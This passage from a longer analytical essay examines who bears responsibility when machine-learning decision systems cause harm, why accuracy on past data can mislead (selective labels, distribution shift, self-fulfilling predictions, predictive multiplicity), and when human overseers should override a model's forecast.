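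In one of the paper's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer did not program that wait and could not have predicted it. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate issue.

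### Unpredictable errors from a chosen objective

The manufacturer did choose the lift's objective, which in the example is to minimise overall waiting time. Compare two ways of carrying 1,000 passengers. In the first, 999 people wait 30 seconds and one waits 30 minutes, so the average is about 32 seconds. In the second, everyone waits 35 seconds. Minimising the average wait favours the first. The manufacturer could instead have minimised the average of the squared waits, which gives long waits much more weight and favours the second. A careful engineer could have seen that the chosen objective allowed the lift to strand somebody, even though nobody could have known that it would strand this executive on this day.

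Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers accepted more false alarms so that it would miss very few cancers. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. But if the program wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, a clinic that tests 900 healthy people should expect 90 false alarms, with a standard deviation of 9. The clinic can't predict which patients will get one, but the total will almost certainly fall between 60 and 120.

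Matthias seems too quick to reject statistical answers like this on the grounds that a known error rate can't rule out a particular error. A carmaker that knows the brakes will fail on one in every thousand of its cars can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones. Likewise, someone decided how many healthy people the cancer program could frighten for each cancer it caught, and that person should be able to defend the ratio. If the ratio is defensible, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a false alarm, but that is because someone made a justified decision.

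So even if Matthias is right about particular errors, the argument mostly doesn't apply to objectives. The engineers behind the care programme could not have named the patients it would pass over, but they knew they had trained it to predict cost. The argument applies more when training determines part of the objective. For example, when an employer asks a language model for the "best" applicants, its developer can't predict whom the model will favour, though the developer still chose to release such an unpredictable model.

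### Many hands and three other barriers

Responsibility can also be hard to assign because too many people contributed. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies could leave nobody to blame even without machine learning. When a partly automated car crashes, for instance, those involved might include the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

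The problem of many hands differs from the one Matthias describes. A woman who designed, built and operated a learning machine alone would not face it, but she might still be unable to predict what the machine would do. By contrast, England's exam grading in 2020 used no machine learning and every step was open to inspection, yet people still disagree about how to divide the blame. Better records of who did what would help with the problem of many hands, but not with predicting what a learning machine will do.

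In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies the list to machine learning.

| Barrier | In 1996 | With machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams and outside suppliers write parts of one system | Teams also reuse datasets and models, including models that another company trained for general purposes |
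| Bugs | Developers treat programming errors as inevitable | Developers treat wrong predictions as a normal part of statistics |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame a machine that has no moral agency | People blame chance, or say the error rate is within the promised limit |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim property rights in software and disclaim liability in the licence | Vendors also cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits, or blame the user |

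The second and third barriers are harder to overcome now than they were in 1996, because some error is unavoidable in a statistical model. If engineers promise that a tumour detector will be 94% accurate and it is, each mistake can look like part of what was promised. Cooper and colleagues reply that the margin of error results from human decisions. One of those decisions is where to set the detector's threshold, which partly determines how many mistakes are missed tumours and how many are false alarms. At 94% accuracy, the detector makes 600 mistakes in 10,000 scans, but patients can't tell from that figure how many are of each kind.

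Developers can also use chance as an excuse. They usually shuffle their training examples, and Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing only the order made a surprising difference to how well a model detected tumours. Developers can't choose what a shuffle will produce, but they can train the model several times and see how much the results vary.

Which errors count as inevitable also changes. As debugging tools improve, failing to fix an error that was once excusable becomes negligent. Cooper and colleagues give the example of unfair discrimination by models. Many computer scientists worked on ways to reduce it, though they could have called it an inherent property of machine learning.

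### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that writers on this subject have concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap*: something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A *moral accountability gap*: people can't explain their decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque model may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
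- A *public accountability gap*: citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Officials who met claimants used to have much of the discretion in welfare cases. Programmers and data analysts now have more of it, and many of them work for private contractors.
- An *active responsibility gap*: people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A technology manager might sincerely believe that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern.

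One of these gaps can exist without the others. Whoever chose cost as the care programme's target may have had a fair excuse at the time, which would leave a gap in blame. But the manufacturer could still have explained what the model predicted to any hospital that asked, so there did not have to be a gap in explanation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci pay particular attention to engineers who never discuss with one another what their product is for. This can do more damage than an unpredictable model, because the team can build a goal into the product that none of its members has thought about.

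### An objective that nobody approved

Suppose a local council uses a model to decide which older residents get home visits from a carer. An analyst chooses the number of needs recorded in visiting carers' notes as the model's target, because those notes are the most detailed records available. An engineer's software turns blank records into zeros. A manager who is short of staff offers visits to the 500 people with the highest scores.

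Residents who have never had a visit have no notes, so the model learns from their records that people like them need nothing. It gives them low scores, they get no visits, and their records stay blank. In effect, the objective is to keep visiting the people carers already visit, though nobody chose that objective. If the engineer had left out the blank records, or the analyst had used doctors' records instead, residents who had never been visited would have had a chance of a visit.

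This case best supports the claim that responsibility for an objective can fall between people. It is worse than what happened at CarCorp because each person here saw only one harmless piece, whereas CarCorp's staff could see the final target, even though they never debated its ethics. The analyst could have asked what the software did with blanks, and the manager could have asked who was on the list, but failing to ask was a small lapse for each of them.

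Somebody should still have tried the finished model on a few residents who had never had a visit. Whoever was in charge of releasing it is at fault for skipping that test, or, if nobody was in charge, the executives who set up the project that way are. So someone is usually to blame, but their fault may be very small compared with the harm. Hundreds of people might go without care because of an oversight that would ordinarily get a manager a mild reprimand.

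The problem gets worse if the analyst works for a vendor and the software comes from volunteers who have never heard of the council. The council is then the only organisation with authority over the whole objective, and it may not know that blanks became zeros.

### Replies to the argument

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. This is a good reason to expect people to keep holding one another responsible. But it doesn't by itself show that the people they blame will deserve it, and Matthias was worried that people would be blamed unjustly.

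Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm from AI leaves too many responsible people, not too few. Anyone who causes a type of harm they were obliged to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example Kiener borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

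Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors mistake a brief break in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because both things happen together. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash even though the other contributed, but the duty to answer may be stronger for one of them.

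By this reasoning, the analyst, the engineer and the manager all owe an explanation to a resident who never got a visit. That seems right, and it would be better than each of them blaming the other two. However, Kiener accepts that people can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care, so a culpability gap could remain even after all three had explained themselves fully.

Another reply is that the organisation can be responsible as a whole. Companies and public bodies are legal persons, and Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers also regard institutions as moral agents. The council could then be to blame for never checking the combined result, even if no employee did anything seriously wrong. However, Porter and colleagues assume that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. If that is right, blaming the council is shorthand for blaming people who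 work there, and it can't account for responsibility that none of them bears. The council example supports the view that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, because the council had a duty to check the whole objective even if it never gave anyone the job.

An organisation can pay compensation and change its procedures whichever view is correct. Cooper and colleagues recommend *strict liability* (liability without proof of fault) for whoever is best placed to prevent certain harms, so that victims could be compensated even if they couldn't work out which of many people was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on this alone, since a rich company may simply pay.

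People could also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, cite several writers who want designers or supervisors to do this, especially in high-stakes settings such as war. The council could require a named director to approve the target, the treatment of missing data and the threshold together. This reply deals most directly with the home visits, because someone would have had to review the whole objective.

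Signing doesn't give a person foresight, though, and a junior employee who signed because her job required it would be a convenient scapegoat. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) say in *Meaningful human control* that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the director would need test results, time to read them and the power to refuse.

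### Tracking and tracing

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely, with two conditions that apply to a machine together with the people and organisations around it.

The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with changes in temperature but not in humidity. The *tracing* condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can and can't do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this person must be able to act on that responsibility.

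The care programme failed the tracking condition because its scores followed cost more closely than illness. The council's model also fails it, because a new resident's needs barely affect the score. The model fails the tracing condition too, since nobody understood the combined effect of the three choices.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an imaginary hiring system that scores recorded interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned from interviews with the employer's current staff and from their performance reviews. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores, so it doesn't know what separates applicants who pass from those who fail. Somebody who helped design the system may meet the tracing condition, but probably nobody in the employer's recruitment office does.

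Critics complain that meaningful human control is ill-defined, and the tracking condition does leave open which reasons are relevant. Someone must decide that first, and a lender and a borrower may disagree. The conditions are more useful for finding faults in a system before its release than for dividing blame afterwards.

### Gaps and diffusion when people act in turn

Jiang and Naumov (2025) study responsibility mathematically in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In their model, each person acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier people did. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if they had an option that would have guaranteed a good one, whatever the people after them did. They call a bad outcome a *gap* if nobody is responsible for it in this sense, and *diffusion* if more than one person is.

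In one of their examples, a prisoner on death row lives only if a clemency board and the governor both support clemency. A designer and a deployer can be in the same position:

| | Deployer sets a good threshold | Deployer sets a bad threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Designer picks a good target | No harm | Harm |
| Designer picks a bad target | Harm | Harm |

If the designer picks a bad target and the deployer then sets a bad threshold, there is a gap in responsibility. The designer could not have guaranteed a good outcome by picking a good target, because the deployer could still have set a bad threshold. Once the target was bad, no threshold the deployer chose could have helped.

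If the deployer can refuse to use the model, and refusing does no harm, then the deployer could have prevented any harm that occurs, so the responsibility gap disappears. An organisation can therefore remove such a gap by giving the last person in the chain the power to refuse.

In another example of diffusion, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved them, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. The order in which people act can also matter. Ann, Bob and Charles are in a dance team that must present a woman and a man in the same colour. If all three choose their costumes at once, nobody can guarantee a match, so a mismatch leaves a gap in responsibility. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a mismatch. If she chooses last, only she is responsible for it.

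As an account of blame, this definition is too demanding. Once the deployer can refuse, the designer is never responsible, even for knowingly picking a terrible target, because the designer can't guarantee that the deployer will behave well. The model also assumes that the deployer knows what the designer chose. A real hospital might not know that its software predicts cost, in which case being able to refuse would be of little use.

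Jiang and Naumov also prove how hard it is to check an arrangement for gaps. The condition for having none is:

for *every* set of choices that ends badly, *some* person had an option that would have ended well for *every* later choice by the others.

That "every, some, every" pattern puts the problem in a class called Π₃, and the proof shows that it is among the hardest there. Ruling out diffusion is among the hardest problems in Π₂, a class with one fewer alternation, and ruling out both at once is, unexpectedly, also among the hardest in Π₂. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly. With 20 people and two options each, a computer could list all 1,048,576 combinations, but with 60 people there are more than a billion billion. These hardness results concern worst cases, and a hospital with four decision-makers can draw the table by hand.

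### Agency laundering

Sometimes a person is responsible for a decision but uses a system to obscure that, which is called *agency laundering*. A manager who wants fewer parents on the staff might tell a model to mark down applicants with career breaks, and then tell those rejected that the computer decided. The manager is still responsible, because they chose the rule, knew what it would do and could have chosen another. Boris Johnson's remark about a "mutant algorithm" also drew attention away from the people who had chosen how to grade pupils, whether or not he intended that.

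Cooper and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, Northpointe's response to journalists who reported racial bias in its COMPAS risk score. The company argued that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which the score showed no bias. Northpointe was right that an imperfect score can't satisfy every common definition when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. But the mathematics doesn't determine which definition to satisfy, and Northpointe didn't defend its choice.

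The public may be fairly willing to blame a machine. Lima and colleagues ran two surveys of 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. Respondents judged human and AI advisers in one survey, and human and AI decision-makers in the other. They blamed the AI about as much as a human who did the same task, but thought humans had a greater duty to oversee the task and protect defendants' rights. The surveys did not test whether people who blamed the AI blamed the organisation behind it less, so they don't show that an organisation can reduce its own blame by using AI.

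An organisation can also avoid blame by letting it fall on an employee who operated the system but had little control over it. An employee in this position is called a *moral crumple zone*. In either case, it helps to ask who could have changed the rule. If the employer in the hiring example kept each version of its instructions, the manager's name will be recorded beside the line about career breaks.

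## What accuracy on past data does and does not show

When someone questions a decision model, its designer or deployer often answers with an accuracy figure, usually from a *held-out test*. In this test, the designer sets aside some past records, trains the model on the rest, and checks how often its output matches the ones set aside. A good result is evidence that the model has learned a real pattern instead of memorising examples, provided the test uses only information that will be available in practice. Ofqual's 2019 test did not meet that condition. Even a sound result applies only to what the records measure and to people like those they cover.

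### Predicting outcomes and copying decisions

A bank might train a model on whether past borrowers repaid their loans, and a company might train one on which employees its managers promoted. Both models reproduce the past, but the bank's learns from borrowers' behavior and the company's from managers' decisions.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls copying past decisions "automating judgment". A model that does this can be cheaper and more consistent than the people it imitates, but it inherits their other faults. If specialists overlook an early sign of disease in medical scans, they label those scans healthy, and the model learns to do the same. A model trained instead on which patients later became ill could learn to spot the sign.

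The worse model can score higher on past data. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, and 30 people in each group deserve promotion. The managers promoted all 30 deserving men but only 15 of the deserving women. A model that copies the managers' decisions scores 100% against the promotion records, while one that picks the 60 deserving people scores 92.5%, because its choices differ from the records for 15 women.

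St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program that copied how its staff chose applicants for interview. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how a staff member wrote it to save work. He studied how the selection panel graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The program marked down women and people from ethnic minorities, whom it identified by surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

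According to the editorial, the program added no new bias to the panel's existing bias. Its high correlation with the panel partly reflected how closely it reproduced the panel's discrimination. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986, and a minister later told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a better-known but less clear example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that a team began work in 2014 on software to score job applicants from one to five stars. Its 500 models were trained on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The models penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs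 more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, attributes the bias to the tool's preference for résumés like the old ones it was trained on. That is a good explanation, but Dastin's report doesn't specify exactly what the models were trained to predict, and his sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. So the case shows that a model can learn from old résumés to penalise women, but not that this model was accurate. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

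Even before they have any data, designers can confuse predicting a decision with determining what it should be. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise for 37 students who had taken a machine learning course. In the team that chose organ transplants, some students said their model would decide who should receive an organ, while others said it would predict who would receive one. Accuracy on hospital records supports only the claim that the model can predict who would receive an organ.

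An arrest is both an outcome for the person arrested and a decision by a police officer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two districts commit an offence, and the police arrest half the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. A model trained on arrests will estimate the risk as 10% in the first district and 5% in the second, although people in both are equally likely to offend. Arrests held out from the same records will confirm both figures, because they too depend partly on where the police look.

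### Outcomes known only for the people selected

Earlier decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can record. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have missed court or committed a crime. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns from, exists only for people selected by an earlier decision.

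The missing answers can make a model less accurate and even reverse its ranking of people. In a simplified medical example, doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to help decide which patients need an invasive test for heart disease. They test most people with an abnormal ECG, but test those with a normal one mainly if other signs are alarming.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
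|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Tested patients | 125 | 900 |
| Tested patients with the disease | 80 (64%) | 360 (40%) |
| Untested patients with the disease | 20 of 875 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model that uses only the ECG and is trained only on tested patients will predict higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one. A held-out test on other tested patients will show the same pattern. If the hospital then uses the model on patients whom doctors have not tested, it will rank their risk in the wrong order.

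Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in real records from an American emergency department. They trained three ECG models on patients who had the invasive test, to predict who would then have a stent or bypass operation. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on the standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance. Among patients who had neither this test nor a stress test, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious heart events or death in the next 30 days. The untested group had 65,854 hospital visits, and the tested group had 2,437.

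Those two results use different outcomes, because untested patients have no test result to check against. That might explain some of the drop, but a second experiment suggests it isn't the main reason. Schubert and colleagues trained more models on patients in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the same untested Americans. A model trained to detect a blocked artery, which often shows on an ECG, scored 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.31. In the tenth of patients that the angina model rated safest, 34.3% had a serious event, compared with 5.7% in the tenth it rated most at risk.

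In the simulations, the reversal happened only when doctors tested selectively and some of the disease did not show on the ECG. Adjusting for selection prevented the reversal when it used everything that had influenced the choice of patients, but not when it used the ECG alone. A hospital rarely records all of those influences. A lender can address the problem more easily by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays, but a court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose.

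### A different population or policy

A model may also be used on people unlike those in its data, or under different rules, which is called *distribution shift*. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for decisions about release before trial. Its designers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data.

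How often a "high risk" flag is right can depend heavily on how common violent offending is. Suppose a tool flags 60% of people who would commit a violent offence and 20% of those who wouldn't. Where 10% of defendants would offend, 1,000 defendants produce 60 correct flags and 180 false ones, so a flag is right 25% of the time. Where only 1% would offend, there are 6 correct flags and 198 false ones, so a flag is right about 3% of the time. The tool ranks people equally well in both places, but a court that kept the same threshold in the second would detain far more harmless people for each offence it prevented.

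A change of policy can end a pattern even when the people stay the same. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted. They did better because doctors often sent them to intensive care. If the hospital used the model to decide who could do without intensive care, it would deny them the treatment that had made the prediction true.

Models can also lose accuracy over time. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually study shifts and selective labels separately, though a deployer can face both. For example, a bank that takes its model to a new region knows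 nothing about the borrowers there and had only partial knowledge of those at home.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

Some predictions change the outcome because people act on them. In an example from *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), drivers avoid a road where an app predicts congestion, which makes the forecast less accurate. Acting on a prediction can also make it more likely to come true. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail because of a high risk score can increase the chance that the defendant reoffends.

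A model can do harm while its accuracy improves if acting on its predictions makes them come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients whose slow-growing tumours give them the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the people it was helping.

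Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of those with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 of those with fast tumours do. The model's score on the same ranking measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Twenty more people die within six months, yet anyone who monitored only the score would think the model was improving.

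Conversely, a model can look less accurate because it helped patients. If doctors give effective treatment to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, so the predictions look too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model whose stated probabilities match what happens both before and after doctors start using it has not changed anybody's outcome. A hospital therefore needs to compare how patients fare with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

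Retraining does not necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers an organisation whose model affects both who applies and who is accepted. The organisation learns only from the people it accepts. In one of the paper's examples, retraining in this way leads to a model arbitrarily far from one that would suit the population its own use creates.

### Averages and individuals

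A test can hide failures even when it uses the right people and the right outcome. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and is right for 94% of 950 typical cases and 30% of 50 atypical ones. It gets 893 + 15 = 908 of the 1,000 cases right, or 90.8%, but tossing a coin would be more accurate for the atypical cases. A second model that is right for 90% of each group scores 90.0% overall, so a designer who compared only the totals would reject it.

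Testing the atypical cases separately would reveal the problem, but the designer has to know which cases are atypical and have enough of them to test. A test of 100 people would include about five atypical cases. Ofqual faced this difficulty in 2020 with able pupils at schools that had no record of top grades.

Two models can also have the same accuracy and give the same person different answers. If each is right about 90 of 100 people, they disagree about no one if they make the same ten mistakes, and about 20 people if none of their mistakes overlap. The deployer can't tell from the test which model to believe about the next applicant. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes how one medical model might put a patient at low risk and an equally good one at high risk, so the choice of model could determine whether the patient is monitored or given intensive care.

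Models with nearly the same accuracy can give the same person different predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) used records of people whom COMPAS had scored for risk of arrest. One model within one percentage point of a baseline model's accuracy gave a different prediction from the baseline for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the baseline. When the target was violent reoffending, 72.9% of African Americans could get conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

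These figures come from searching for disagreement, so they measure how different a model could be, not how different a typical alternative is. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed much more often than the theoretical worst case. It also tested giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, which makes the result depend less on an arbitrary choice of model. But this also makes a dangerous person more likely to get a low score, so whoever adopts it is deciding how to weigh that error against giving a safe person a high score.

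### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues turn several of these problems into a general case against using accuracy to justify a model. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then making decisions about them on that basis. A bank's repayment model qualifies, while a program that copies an admissions panel doesn't. The argument runs as follows:

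1. The public accepts these systems because their developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system must at least keep those promises to be legitimate.
2. Seven problems, which arise from the way developers build and use such systems, undermine the promises.
3. Technical changes can't remove the problems without giving up what makes the approach attractive.
4. People should therefore presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

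The problems include badly chosen targets, distribution shift, unequal errors between groups, the difficulty of offering a real appeal without losing the savings from automation, and people changing their behaviour to get a better score. For example, one proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients who stood to gain the most years of life. Critics objected that patients would have less reason to look after their kidneys, since losing them younger would improve their chances of a transplant.

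Sixth, many events in people's lives are hard to predict. Epic, an American health software company, said its model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In a 2021 study, it scored 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the single version meant for all hospitals.

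The most fundamental problem is that a correct prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. A university might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't keep a student who is moving to another city. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal to postpone hip and knee replacements for patients likely to die within a year of the operation. The proposal's own figures suggest that this would avoid 10,512 futile operations but delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The model also doesn't predict which patients would benefit most from a new joint.

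Wang and colleagues tested the argument by reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, in which they found 47 possible examples. They studied eight consequential ones in detail, including COMPAS and the care programme that predicted cost, and found at least partial evidence of every problem in every case. Some of that evidence is indirect, because companies disclose little or because it comes from similar systems. The 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version says its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

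They don't want to ban every such model. A travel agency needs little justification for predicting who might want a holiday, far less than a court needs for jailing people. For scarce goods, they suggest published categories or a lottery among qualified people. American states, for example, gave early Covid-19 vaccines to groups such as health workers and the elderly, so people could see the rule and argue about it.

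The conclusion about the burden of proof is persuasive for high-stakes decisions, since the developer has the data and the person affected usually doesn't. But the test in the first premise is whether a system lives up to its developer's claims. A model could fall short of those claims and still make fewer mistakes than the judges or loan officers it replaces. Wang and colleagues accept that a lack of better alternatives could make a flawed system legitimate, so its legitimacy depends largely on how well people decide without it.

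### Why past data may still be the best guide

The strongest reply to all these criticisms is that human judgement also relies on past cases. Recht cites the statistician Austin Bradford Hill's 1952 response to doctors who said that every patient was unique. Hill argued that if this uniqueness ruled out statistics, it also ruled out clinical experience, because doctors choose treatments by remembering what happened to earlier patients, sometimes only two or three.

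Human decision-makers also face many of the same gaps in the evidence. A loan officer never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, and a judge who moves to a quieter county may overestimate how many defendants are dangerous. Decision-makers like these are less likely than a model's designer to have a record of their errors.

Direct comparisons mostly favour statistical prediction over expert judgment. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 men who came before the Illinois parole board by counting how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each. When he predicted that a man would keep to his parole, he was right 86% of the time. Two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, although they could answer "uncertain". When Burgess predicted a violation, he was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychologist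 Paul Meehl collected more such studies in a 1954 book, and later reviews had similar results. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, formulas were clearly better in 46%, experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two were close in 48%.

Recht explains why this is almost inevitable when the measure is average accuracy. Suppose 100 prisoners look identical in the data and 70 of them would keep to their parole. A formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who has no other useful information and picks 70 likely successes by feel can expect to be right only 58 times, on 49 of the successes and 9 of the failures. To beat the formula, she needs to know something that helps her tell the likely successes from the likely failures.

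Recht's argument for using formulas applies only to questions with a few possible answers, where the data are machine-readable and the future resembles the past. The argument also relies on average performance, while the person affected by a decision cares about one case. If new cases are completely unlike the old ones, both the expert and the formula will do poorly.

This reply is a good reason not to discard an accurate model just because its data are old or incomplete, since the people who would replace it may have worse evidence. It is a much weaker defense of a model that copies decisions, because agreeing with a panel can't show that the model is better than the panel. It also doesn't remove the danger of scale, because a mistaken view of risk in a widely used model can affect hundreds of courts at once, while a judge with the same view affects one courtroom.

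## Overriding a forecast believed to be wrong

An expert who knows only what is in the data can't expect to beat a good formula, as Recht's example of the 100 prisoners shows. But the person looking at a case often knows something that isn't in the data, such as what a caller has just told a child-protection hotline. That person has to decide whether the extra fact justifies overriding the model.

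An *override* goes against the model's recommendation in a particular case. The overseer must see the recommendation before the decision takes effect and must have the power to decide otherwise. Several other ways of resisting a model are easy to confuse with an override:

| Action | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One decision, before it takes effect | A judge releases a defendant whom the tool recommends detaining |
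| Appeal | One decision, afterwards, usually at the request of the person affected | A school contests a pupil's calculated grade |
| Deferral | Who decides a type of case, under a rule set in advance | A model gives no answer on unclear scans and leaves them to a radiologist |
| Changed threshold | The recommendation for everyone whose score lies between the old line and the new one | A court raises the risk at which its tool recommends detention from 20% to 30% |
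| Shutdown | Every decision | Ofqual withdraws its calculated grades |

Suppose a judge thinks her risk assessment tool is too harsh and releases everyone whose estimated risk is between 20% and 30%. Each release is an override, but she is effectively changing the threshold one case at a time. She may be right, but her reason applies equally to other judges' defendants, so the court should set the threshold for all of them. To override a forecast because it is wrong, she needs a reason to think it is wrong for that particular defendant.

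### Meehl's argument and the broken leg

In the comparisons that Paul Meehl and later reviewers collected, formulas usually matched or beat experts. Those results suggest an argument against ever overriding:

1. On average, the formula predicts at least as well as the expert.
2. When the expert overrides, her forecast replaces the formula's.
3. She can't reliably tell which of her disagreements with the formula are justified.
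4. She will therefore make fewer mistakes if she always follows the formula.

The argument fails without the third premise. An expert who is right 70% of the time could still improve on a formula that is right 80% of the time if she overrode it only when her reasons for disagreeing were strongest.

Meehl accepted that people sometimes have good reason to disagree with a statistical prediction. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a sensible person who learns that the professor has just broken his leg would abandon that estimate.

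A broken leg is a good reason to override the forecast because it is too rare for the formula to have learned from past cases, is easy to verify, and nearly settles the outcome by itself. An impression that the professor looked tired is also missing from the formula, but it is vague and weak evidence. The professor's habit of staying in on weeknights is better evidence, but the formula may already include it, in which case an expert who lowers the forecast because of it counts the same fact twice.

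In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Whether a given group of overseers does the same depends on how often they are right when they disagree with the model.

### How often an overseer has to be right

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and gets C of them right. An overseer reverses k answers, of which w were wrong. She corrects w mistakes and turns k − w right answers into mistakes, so the number of right answers becomes

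C + w − (k − w) = C + 2w − k

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding the model helps only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases people override.

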